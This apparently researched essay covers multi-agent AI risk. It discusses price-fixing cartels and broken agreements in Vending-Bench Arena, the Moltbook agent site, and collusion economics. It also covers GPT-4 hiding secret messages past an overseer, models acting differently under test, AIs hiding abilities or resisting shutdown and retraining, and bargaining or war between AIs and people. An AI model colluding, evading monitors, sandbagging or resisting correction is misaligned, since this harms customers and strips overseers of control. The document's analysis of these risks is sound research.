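In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine test, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Its successor Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models had, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed the trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model was the only one of three competitors to propose fixing prices, and that it formed cartels in 9 of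 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks over a simulated year. They used human pseudonyms, but each knew the others were AIs. When all three were paying $1.50 a bottle, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Over the year, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one (Vending Times, 2026). Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200 (TechFeed).

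The model that kept its promises most often came last, but the one that broke them most often did not win, and a single contest can't show whether cheating was profitable. The score also counted only money. A real vending company that fixed prices by email would be creating evidence that prosecutors could use. An agent that took this into account might behave differently, though other models might continue fixing prices without leaving a written record.

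### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 to AI agents only. Most used OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Within days, agents were debating whether they were conscious, drafting a constitution and spreading a religion called Crustafarianism. Some posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity".

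The site soon claimed 1.5 million agents, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later reported over two million registered. Both figures overstate participation. Security researchers found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. Only about 120,000 agents posted anything in the first 40 days.

#### How much people directed

The database also allowed anyone to post as any agent, so a striking message might have come straight from a person. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who keeps stepping in makes the intervals uneven. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% had regular timing, 55% had irregular timing, and the rest fell in between.

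Li was able to check the method because the site shut down for 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. If the agents that posted irregularly had attentive owners, these agents should have returned first. They did, making up 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, compared with 37% overall.

Li then traced six famous episodes, among them the religion and the anti-human manifestos, and found that none had clearly started with an agent acting alone. Four accounts had produced about a third of all comments. Timing is still an imperfect clue to human involvement. An agent may post irregularly because its computer was switched off, and one that posts regularly may be advertising a cryptocurrency on its owner's instructions.

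Moltbook told agents to download a checklist from its server at regular intervals and carry it out, so even agents whose owners never intervened were following a script. Whoever edited the checklist had more influence over the agents than any agent did. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the site's instructions with what the agents did. New limits on posting changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. After the site redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts fell by half.

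#### What researchers measured

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments by AI agents and found very little conversation. More than 90% of the agents that posted never returned to a discussion they had started. In 86% of discussions, no reply received a reply of its own. When one agent responded to another, the second responded back 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. Nearly all the agents ignored the communities that matched their profiles.

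About two-thirds of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined had no logical connection to the post above them. It is hard to see what kind of society would be built on such comments, so it seems unlikely that the agents were social in a way that looks nothing like human friendship. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises that possibility, which would make counting replies the wrong test.

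The religion and the manifestos were not typical of the site's mood. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) analysed 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and rated two-thirds of them neutral. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts. Much of the talk was about cryptocurrency, memory and the site itself. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, by elsiejang1, argues that the posts may have been so similar partly because most of the agents were copies of the same Claude model. If so, the apparent shared culture could be the habits of one model.

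The harm on Moltbook was more ordinary than the headlines suggested. Agents publicly posted passwords, access keys for paid services and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Others shared methods for breaking into computers. Users of a human site might have complained about such posts or voted them down, but only 1,084 of Moltbook's 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

### What might change as agents improve

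More capable AI agents will almost certainly still form shared conventions, and would probably agree on them faster. People form conventions, and so do simulated agents far simpler than any language model, because this requires only repeated interaction and a reward for making the same choice. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention is much less likely to carry over to more capable agents, since it differed enormously even between versions of Llama.

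High prices will probably persist too, at least where a few sellers can watch one another. They have appeared with trial-and-error programs, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and an agent that is better at pursuing profit has more reason to find them. These results don't show whether such arrangements could hold among many superhuman agents. Capability isn't the only influence, however. Opus 4.8 colluded less than the models before it, and changing how the sellers were connected to the market was enough to lower prices, so developers and regulators have some means of reducing collusion.

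Whoever writes the shared instructions will probably also keep their influence, because people want agents that follow instructions. That influence might weaken if agents became more loyal to their owners than to the site they were using. For example, a shopping agent should ignore a marketplace's advice to buy the most expensive brand.

By contrast, the empty conversations on Moltbook look like a design fault, since its agents had no lasting memory of one another and no reason to return to a discussion. The fifty agents that Alisch and colleagues studied did have memories, and some of them formed lasting ties without any goal. Posting a password in public helps neither the agent nor its owner, so more competent agents should do it less often.

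The violence in some of the simulated towns is harder to explain. Models released around the same time behaved very differently from the same starting conditions, which suggests that training mattered more than ability. If so, greater ability alone would not end the violence or make it inevitable.

Indifference to punishment and patience with a cheating record-keeper are probably weaknesses of present agents. An agent that planned further ahead would consider how a punishment would affect it, and would notice that its complaints never succeeded. But it might hide its crimes to avoid punishment instead of giving them up. Sol's one-cent betrayal was easy to spot because Sol acted immediately and openly. A better strategist might keep the agreement for months, until it could gain far more by breaking it.

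## Would many superhuman AIs restrain one another or combine against people?

Superhuman AIs might do both, competing with one another for energy and land while cooperating to limit how much people get. Bargaining theory suggests that rivalry among AIs would protect people mainly while people can still offer something the AIs want, or can do serious damage if the AIs refuse to deal with them. Nobody has observed superhuman AIs, so these arguments rest on models of firms and states and on a few small experiments.

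The hopeful view is that AIs would restrain one another, as rivals do in politics and markets. James Madison wanted officials in each branch of the American government to have their own motives for resisting the other branches, so that liberty would not depend on good rulers. A shopkeeper who overcharges loses customers to the shop next door, even if neither shopkeeper cares about them. Similarly, if one company's agents tried to cheat people or seize power, rival agents would have the skill to notice and a motive to expose them. People would not have to outwit any AI as long as the AIs stayed rivals.

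The fear is that AIs would find it easier to make deals with one another than with people. Two agents can exchange thousands of offers before a person has read the first, and if they run on the same weights, each can predict the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software agents could in theory also read each other's code. That would let them trust promises that a person could not check, though nobody has yet made it practical.

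If two AI blocs held 48% and 47% of the world's power and people held the other 5%, either bloc could beat the other with people's help. Both would therefore have reason to court people, as large parties court a small one in a hung parliament. But the blocs could instead make a deal with each other and divide everything. The outcome depends largely on whether a bloc finds it easier to make and trust a deal with people or with the other bloc.

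Rivalry between powerful states has sometimes destroyed weaker states and sometimes protected them. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them wanted another to control it, and the guarantee held for 75 years.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

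Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of AI groups into three kinds. One is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. In one experiment, they trained one driving model on the American rule for letting emergency vehicles pass and another on the Indian rule, so one pulled right and the other left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

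Conflict, in the broad sense used here, occurs when agents with different aims reach one outcome although another available outcome would have helped some of them and hurt none. It includes wars and fishing a lake until it is empty. In a test of 15 language models managing shared resources such as a fishery, even the most advanced prevented a collapse only 54% of the time.

The previous section covered collusion in simulated markets. Hammond and colleagues also describe a real case. After German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

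More capable agents should miscoordinate less, because they can tell each other what they plan to do. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because they arise from the agents' aims. Hammond and colleagues compare AIs that settle human disputes to adults who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

For AIs to check one another without endangering people, they must be rivals enough not to collude, but not so hostile that their conflicts harm people. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the example of two states that use AI agents for cyberattack and defence. Each agent learns that aggression works best, and the attacks escalate until they cause damage outside the computers.

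Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors behind these failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or cannot prove what they know, so good deals fail | The seller of a sound used car cannot convince the buyer that it is sound |
| Network effects | Faults spread through connected agents, or appear in all of them at once | Many agents built on one model make the same mistake |
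| Selection pressures | Users and developers keep whichever agents win | A firm replaces an honest negotiating agent with a ruthless one |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another faster than people can step in | Trading algorithms worsened the 2010 crash, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot bind themselves lose deals, and agents that can may make binding threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the leaders were incapacitated |
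| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Termites build mounds that no single termite could build; there is no clear case yet among advanced AIs |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine agents that are harmless separately | Two models together produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, and each alone less than 3% |

Agents' loyalty to their principals can even add to these problems. Loyal agents may miss a deal because each protects its principal's secrets, and loyal pricing agents may collude because their principals profit from it.

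### When collusion lasts

A cartel tempts each member to cheat. In the standard model, every seller charges a high price until somebody undercuts the others, and then they all compete for good. A cheat earns a large profit once and gives up the cartel's profits afterwards, so the choice depends on patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ (delta), which is the value today of £1 due in the next round. A seller with a δ of 0 cares only about today, and one with a δ near 1 cares almost as much about the next round. Keeping the agreement pays if

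δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Suppose two sellers each earn 5 per round by charging a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes the combined profit of 10 for one round, and competition then reduces both profits to 0. The condition is then δ ≥ (10 − 5) / (10 − 0), or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, earning 5 every round forever is worth 10 today, the same as undercutting.

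Collusion is harder to sustain among more sellers. With ten sellers, each earns 1 by colluding and could take 10 by cheating, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.9. With a hundred, it must be at least 0.99. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors. This calculation is the best mathematical support for the hope that a large population of AIs could not combine.

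Speed weakens that hope because the next round comes sooner. If sellers value £1 next year at 90p today and set prices once a year, up to ten of them can sustain a cartel. If they set prices daily, δ rises to about 0.9997, and the same calculation allows more than 3,000. But the limit depends on how quickly the others notice cheating and respond. If a secret discount stays hidden for a month, the limit falls to 114. A regulator might therefore achieve more by hiding sellers' prices from their rivals than by bringing in another hundred sellers, although customers need to see prices and a rival's agent could pose as a customer.

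Shared weights could make collusion easier still. An agent considering a price cut might reason that a copy of itself, looking at the same figures, will make the same choice. If it is certain of this, it will expect to split the customers with the copy rather than capture the whole market. Its expected profit from the cut drops from 10 to just under 5, so even a seller that cares only about immediate profit has no reason to cheat. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Copies with different instructions and memories would also be less predictable to each other, and agents from different developers even less so. In the vending contest described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut two other companies' models as soon as they had agreed on a price.

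The formula shows when a cartel can survive, but not whether one will form. Sellers must settle on the same high price, though they may not need to discuss it. Hammond and colleagues note that two AIs can coordinate because they share a common origin, which blurs the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion. AIs that do talk may be able to hide it. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 slipped secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time by hiding them in ordinary text. This matters beyond pricing because many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use one AI to watch another.

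### AIs as police

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AIs policing other AIs. Some AIs in the model leave a share of resources to people, while selfish ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors can cancel that advantage by catching selfish AIs and taking away part of what they have.

Suppose the generous AIs leave 10% of their resources to people, and the monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 40% of their resources. A selfish AI can then expect to lose 20%, which is more than the 10% it gains by being selfish, so selfish AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, some of them will be selfish too and will let offenders go. Once selfish AIs make up more than half of the population, their expected loss drops below 10% and they take over the population.

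Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Developers who retire a bad model and customers who abandon it both count as monitors, so people could do some of the monitoring themselves. They would do it badly if a superhuman AI could hide its selfishness from them, and the best monitor available may then be an AI from a rival developer. Mohseni also assumes that AIs that keep more resources spread faster, which need not be true while people decide which AIs to copy.

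### What people could get from a deal

If AIs did combine, people would have to bargain with them as a single opponent. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, two rational sides have some settlement that both prefer to fighting, because they could share what fighting would use up or destroy.

Suppose everything that people and the AIs want is worth 1 in total. People would have a 0.05 chance of winning a fight, and fighting would reduce their payoff by 0.03 and the AIs' by 0.10. People can expect 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 from fighting, so they should accept any larger share. The AIs can expect 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so they would concede up to 0.15. The bargaining range, the set of divisions both sides prefer to a fight, gives people between 0.02 and 0.15.

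| Situation | People's chance of winning | People's cost | AIs' cost | Share people could expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are much weaker | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| The sides are equal | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| People are much weaker and can do little damage | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

A better chance of winning raises the whole range of people's possible shares, while being able to do more damage to the AIs raises only the top. For people who would almost certainly lose, most of the best possible share comes from the damage they could do, which AIs could reduce by keeping backups and guarding their power stations. The range doesn't determine where the two sides would settle, and AIs that negotiated better than people would push people's share down towards 0.02.

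Divisions among the AIs would improve these numbers for people. A bloc that fought people while a rival bloc stood by would end up weaker relative to that rival. If its losses from a fight rose from 0.10 to 0.30 as a result, the most it would concede to people would rise from 0.15 to 0.35. People's chance of winning would also rise if some AIs fought on their side, though those allies would want something in return.

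Mohseni compares a deal with life before AI, rather than with a fight as Fearon's range does, and finds that both sides can accept a peaceful deal that still leaves people worse off than if they had never met the AIs. Unless the AIs care about people, people need enough leverage to avoid this. Their leverage is the fraction of the AIs' output that depends on human help, plus the fraction that people could destroy. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AIs would lose 5% of their output without human help, and people could destroy another 2%, people's leverage would be only 7%, and the AIs would reject any deal that gave people the 10%.

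AIs might compete for human partners, which would raise people's share, but only up to what human help is worth to an AI, which is 5% in this example. American farmers competed to buy horses, but that competition didn't protect the horses once tractors could do the work. The number of horses and mules in the country then fell by more than half.

### Why the sides might fight anyway

If a deal is always available, we need to explain why a war would happen. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies two of Fearon's explanations to AI. The easier one to understand is that the two sides disagree about how likely each is to win. If people believed their chance was 0.30 while the AIs put it at 0.05, people would demand at least 0.27 and the AIs would offer at most 0.15, so they could not agree.

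In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile. AIs with superhuman forecasting ability might know the true odds, but they would still have to convince people who had good reason to suspect a bluff.

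The other explanation is a commitment problem, which arises when power is shifting. Suppose people and AIs divide a prize worth 1 every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would settle the division for all ten years. The costs of fighting are the same as before. People have a 0.5 chance of winning a war in the first year, but only a 0.05 chance from the second year on.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.03 = 4.97 to people. If they wait, the AIs will concede at most 0.05 × 9 + 0.10 = 0.55 over the remaining nine years. Even if the AIs gave up the entire first year's prize, peace would bring people only 1.55. Both sides would do better with an equal split every year, because each would get 5, while a war would give the AIs only 4.90. But the AIs would have no reason to keep splitting equally once they were stronger, so people could not rely on a promise to do so.

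Some compromises would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch, which weakens any AI that accepts it, and a right to self-improvement, which strengthens any AI that gets it. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave less time to adjust the terms than gradual change does. Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities.

People and an AI can also end up fighting because each fears the other will attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper, models a game in which people either trust an AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace can last if each side expects the other to keep it. Once the AI no longer expects to lose by confronting people, the only stable outcome is that both attack, and the AI gets closer to that point if it expects people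 to attack.

People might halt AI development before the balance of power shifted, as they do in Mohseni's model when they expect a bad enough deal later. To decide well when to halt, they would need to know how capable the AIs were. But if people halt any AI that looks too capable, even a friendly AI that wants to continue has a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni suggests binding AIs to future terms while people can still refuse to continue development, but the arrangement would have to hold against AIs that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

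States face a similar problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country whose AI could easily overpower its neighbours might reassure them. The country could instruct its AI to respect their sovereignty, but training sometimes fails to make an AI follow its instructions, and the neighbours have no reliable way to check. The paper also considers whether deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities would work better. A balance wouldn't require anyone to believe a promise, but it would be hard to maintain if one developer's AI suddenly improved.

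### The orangutan objection

Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because bargaining models aren't useful when one side is so much stronger that it has no reason to negotiate.

Some sceptics compare people living among superhuman AIs to orangutans living among people. Voluntary trade has made people rich, and laws have mostly stopped them from taking one another's property, but orangutans have gained almost nothing from this. Although they climb better than any person, they can't sign a contract or go to court. Rivalries between states and between companies haven't saved their forests either. Superhuman AIs could likewise be scrupulously honest with one another while people lost their land and savings.

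People can refuse a deal, unlike orangutans, but they already agree to bad deals with human sellers, and an AI that persuades better than champion debaters could get them to accept worse ones. Somebody would have to identify which trades were actually good for people, and that is a large part of the problem of giving AIs the right values. Voluntary exchange was supposed to make solving that problem unnecessary.

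The best reply is that AIs divided among themselves may want a shared order that also protects people. The strongest AI this year may be far from the strongest next year. If AIs seize people's property because people are weak, every AI that expects a stronger successor has reason to worry about its own property. A general rule against taking from the weak would help protect these AIs later, and it would cost them little if people owned only a small part of a huge economy. People also start from a much better position than orangutans did, because they own almost everything now and are writing the first rules. Mohseni describes the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that a law all parties accept matters most, and that people could then live on income from what they own.

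However, AIs could protect themselves with a narrower rule that no AI may take from another AI. This rule would be just as clear, and it would also let them divide people's property among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers reduced the risk of war among themselves by agreeing on rules for claiming African territory, without any African state taking part.

AIs would find it harder to exclude people if the two groups' affairs were closely tied. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies, an AI that tampered with the share register to rob people would make its own holdings less secure. Many AIs would also work for people, so an attack on people would be an attack on other AIs' clients. Legal rights might give AIs more to lose if the existing order broke down. These ties would weaken if AIs came to trade mainly with one another, as the automated firms do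 in Critch's story.

Any such order also needs an enforcer. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case its concern for people matters, or a constraint built into the AIs themselves. A shared order would still depend on some powerful AIs having the right values. One well-disposed AI might not be enough, because others that cared a little about people could rely on it to look after them, keep more resources for themselves and become more powerful than it.

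## Could the same law bind AI agents and people?

Much of today's law could apply to both AI agents and people. If an agent broke a contract or defrauded a customer, a judge could apply the same rule to it as to a person. Enforcing the judgment would be harder. Courts threaten people with the loss of money or freedom, but an agent may own nothing, copy itself before the trial and outlast whoever set it to work. Lawyers have proposed making its owner pay, training it to obey the law, or making it a legal person that can own property and pay its own fines. Some think that legal rights would also give AIs a reason to stay peaceful, but this works only while AIs gain from dealing with people.

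### Three roles for agents

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder uses AI agents instead of hiring staff. One agent researches the market, another builds a prototype and a third prepares the investor pitch, all without supervision.

In practice these agents are subjects of law, because what they do is either lawful or not. The research agent may have copied data from websites that forbid it, the prototype may infringe a patent, and the forecasts in the pitch may be fraudulent. But many crimes require a guilty mind, and courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. The founder intended no fraud, and it is unclear what would count as intent in an agent. One solution is to ask whether the act would have been unlawful if a person had done it. Recent AI laws in California and New York already describe some risks this way, as conduct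 that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

The agents also use the law. The research agent may buy data under a contract, and if the data never arrives, somebody has to sue. An agent can't sue in its own name because it isn't a legal person, but it could use websites that already offer this service to hire a human to help. The cost now keeps many small disputes out of court, so agents that could draft a claim in seconds might overwhelm judges.

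Finally, agents are beginning to make and enforce law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt worries that superhuman agents could change rules faster than people can learn them, write judgments that people can't understand, or demand precautions that no human could take. They could also detect and punish every minor offence. That would leave no room for civil disobedience, and people might be punished for breaking an unjust law before they could challenge it in court.

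### Who pays, and what deters?

The three main designs deal differently with agents that copy themselves or outlast their owners.

| Design | Who pays | What deters | If the agent copies itself | If it outlasts its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the principal | The user, owner or developer | The principal's fear of paying | Investigators must trace every copy to a principal | There may be nobody left to pay |
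| Law-following AI | Nobody, unless another rule names a payer | Training replaces deterrence | Copies inherit the training and its faults | It keeps obeying unless somebody retrains it |
| Legal personhood | The agent, from its own property | The agent's risk of losing that property | It may pass its money to a copy | Victims can still sue it |

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) prefers to hold principals responsible for what their AI agents do. The law already treats a contract made by a trading program as its user's contract. Chesterman would add strict duties of oversight, ways to trace an agent's code, and financial security for any harm. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy could still pay victims after an owner died or went bankrupt, if the law required it to stay in place for as long as the agent ran.

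Arbel and colleagues argue that holding principals liable can't be enough. If a Walmart employee started killing people and the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no legal reason to stop, despite being the person best able to prevent the killings. An owner could check everything an agent did, but then there would be little point in having the agent. The comparison is imperfect because a developer shapes its agents' characters through training, which Walmart does not do with its employees. Making developers pay for the harm their agents cause would therefore give them a reason to train less harmful ones.

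Law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, relies on training of this kind. It is designed to refuse actions that would be unlawful if a person took them. Kolt explains its appeal by contrasting two ideas of obedience. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a bad man who cares only about avoiding punishment, while the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. An agent that accepted the law in Hart's sense would obey even when nobody was watching, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. An agent told only to make as much money as it legally could might find loopholes that no human would notice.

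Kolt reports that telling current agents to obey the relevant law sometimes improves their behaviour. Confirming that a superhuman agent was law-abiding would be much harder. Models often detect tests and act differently during them, so an agent could pass every test and later break the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Even an agent that always obeyed the law could cause an accident, and someone would still need to compensate the victim.

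Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have it, and so does a river in New Zealand. Chesterman accepts that most states could give it to AI, but thinks none should do so yet. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which would have no assets to pay with.

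Letting agents own property would answer that objection. A court could then fine an agent, and an agent that needed money for computing time would want to avoid the fine, whatever it thought of the law. Kolt doubts that such penalties would always work, because a superhuman agent might be impossible to disable and might have motives unlike those of people or companies. There is little evidence from current models. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which models respond to changes in legal penalties. But in one of the simulated towns described earlier, an agent kept committing crimes after dozens of punishments, although its instructions had pushed it towards crime.

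### Which agent should the court punish?

A fine won't deter an agent that can pass its savings to a copy with the same goals. If the law counted agents by their goals, it would treat the two as one, but courts would need a practical way to identify those goals.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Every official act would carry the company's digital certificate, so a court would hold the A-corp responsible for a purchase without having to work out which copy of an AI had approved it. A public register would show who owned the company. If the owner died, the heirs could inherit the shares, and the company would remain liable for its debts.

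The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might spend the company's money on their own projects. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent with consistent goals, and the threat of a fine would influence it as it does an ordinary company.

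This approach deals with conflict inside an A-corp better than with cooperation between A-corps. A group of AI copies with the same goals could run fifty A-corps, do all the risky work through one that owned almost nothing, and abandon it when a victim sued. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp costs money, but that would discourage the scheme only if the law required each one to hold enough money to cover the harm it might do. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have underfunded a company or used it for fraud, but a court would first have to discover that the fifty A-corps were working together.

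Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's losses to the value of their stake, so a careful owner could use an agent without risking a home or savings. Chesterman fears that such limits would let developers disclaim responsibility for what they had built, but he would accept companies designed for AI if the limits were open and followed ordinary company law. So the two proposals differ mainly on how much of the loss humans should bear.

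### Could rights keep the peace?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AIs some legal rights would make people safer. It considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as people and have different goals. Under present law, the company that owns such an AI may switch it off or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so, because it sees any work the AI does for its own purposes as wasted. The AI has equally good reason to resist. Governments would probably help the company, so the AI might have to disempower people in general to be safe.

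Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AIs. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| What happens | Payoffs if AIs have no rights | Payoffs if AIs can make enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only people attack | People 5,000, AIs 0 | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Only AIs attack | People 0, AIs 5,000 | People 0, AIs 5,000 |
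| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, if they trade for long enough |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

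People and AIs couldn't avoid conflict by signing a contract not to fight, because a war might leave no court to enforce it. Giving AIs only a right not to be switched off would not help much either. That right would burden people without benefiting them, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it eventually.

Small trades are different because courts can enforce them and both sides gain. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. AIs would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged them or their property. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, improve themselves or have extensive privacy, because these rights could make AIs much more powerful or hide how powerful they were.

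Even with these rights, a side that expects an attack is still better off attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But humans have similar abilities and needs, so these cases are weak evidence about trade with superhuman AIs.

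The result also depends on patience, because no number of trades is enough to keep the peace if one side is too impatient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. If δ is the discount factor between one trade and the next, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that valued £1 next year at 90p today would value endless daily trade at about 10,400, but endless weekly trade at only about 1,500, so with weekly trade it would rather attack. Peace would be easier to keep if the gains from each trade were larger or the winner's prize were smaller.

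### When AIs no longer need people

People would begin with plenty to sell to AIs, including land, power stations and computers. Salib and Goldstein accept that once AIs had bought what they wanted, peace would depend on whether human work was still valuable to them.

The same law might bind AI agents and people even if AIs were better at every job, because each could still gain from trading with the other. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees by doing so, so she pays Betty $300 to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing tax returns, because she gives up less to do it. Similarly, an AI with very valuable uses for its computing time might pay people to maintain its servers.

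This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is shortest of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people need energy to live, so an AI that was short of energy would do the work itself, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might invent fusion power and then be short of chips instead. But making and running more chips takes land and energy, so the AI might soon want what people need. Even where hiring people is worthwhile, their pay might not cover their food.

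Peace could also break down before human work lost its value. Suppose both sides know that only 1,000 more trades will be worth making. Those trades are worth 3,000 to the AIs, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. People can do the same calculation, so they have a reason to attack first, which gives the AIs a reason to attack even sooner. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation lasts only if the number of trades has no fixed limit. Uncertainty about when human work will lose its value therefore helps keep the peace, but AIs with superhuman forecasting ability might know sooner than people.

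So the argument can hold even if AIs are better than people at everything, but not if they could do without people and defeat them with few losses. Rights might even help AIs reach that point, by letting them earn money and spend it on weapons or on improving themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore restrict both, and set penalties by how much power an AI had gained rather than how much harm it had done. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would make war more damaging for AIs and so widen the bargaining range. These safeguards would work only if people could detect violations and protect the system from AIs that planned better than they did.

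### One agent, a thousand votes

Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can make contracts and own property in countries where they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because the country would lose their business. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but this example suggests that AIs could trade securely without the vote. The case for letting AIs vote would be stronger if they turned out to be conscious or to have interests that mattered morally.

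If each agent had one vote, agents could win elections by copying themselves. In a town where people would vote by 5,100 to 4,900 to keep a park, an agent that wants a data centre there could make a thousand copies of itself, and the park would lose by 5,900 to 5,100. The agent's opponents could make copies too, so the side that could afford the most computing power would win.

In their 2021 essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that institutions would have to change before people could safely share the world with minds that are so easy to copy. They also want people to plan in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. Any workable voting system would have to keep anyone from gaining political power by copying minds. One way is to limit copying, and another is to make all the copies share the original's vote, so that each of the thousand copies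 in the town would have a thousandth of a vote.

Sharing votes in this way would require officials to know which agents were copies. An agent could get round the rule by training a new model with different weights and the same goals. Counting agents by their goals would stop that, but it would penalise voters for agreeing. Two people who want the same things still get two votes, and two AIs that had reached the same opinion independently might have an equally good claim to two. Counting by goals makes sense for punishment, because punishment has to affect whoever made the decision.

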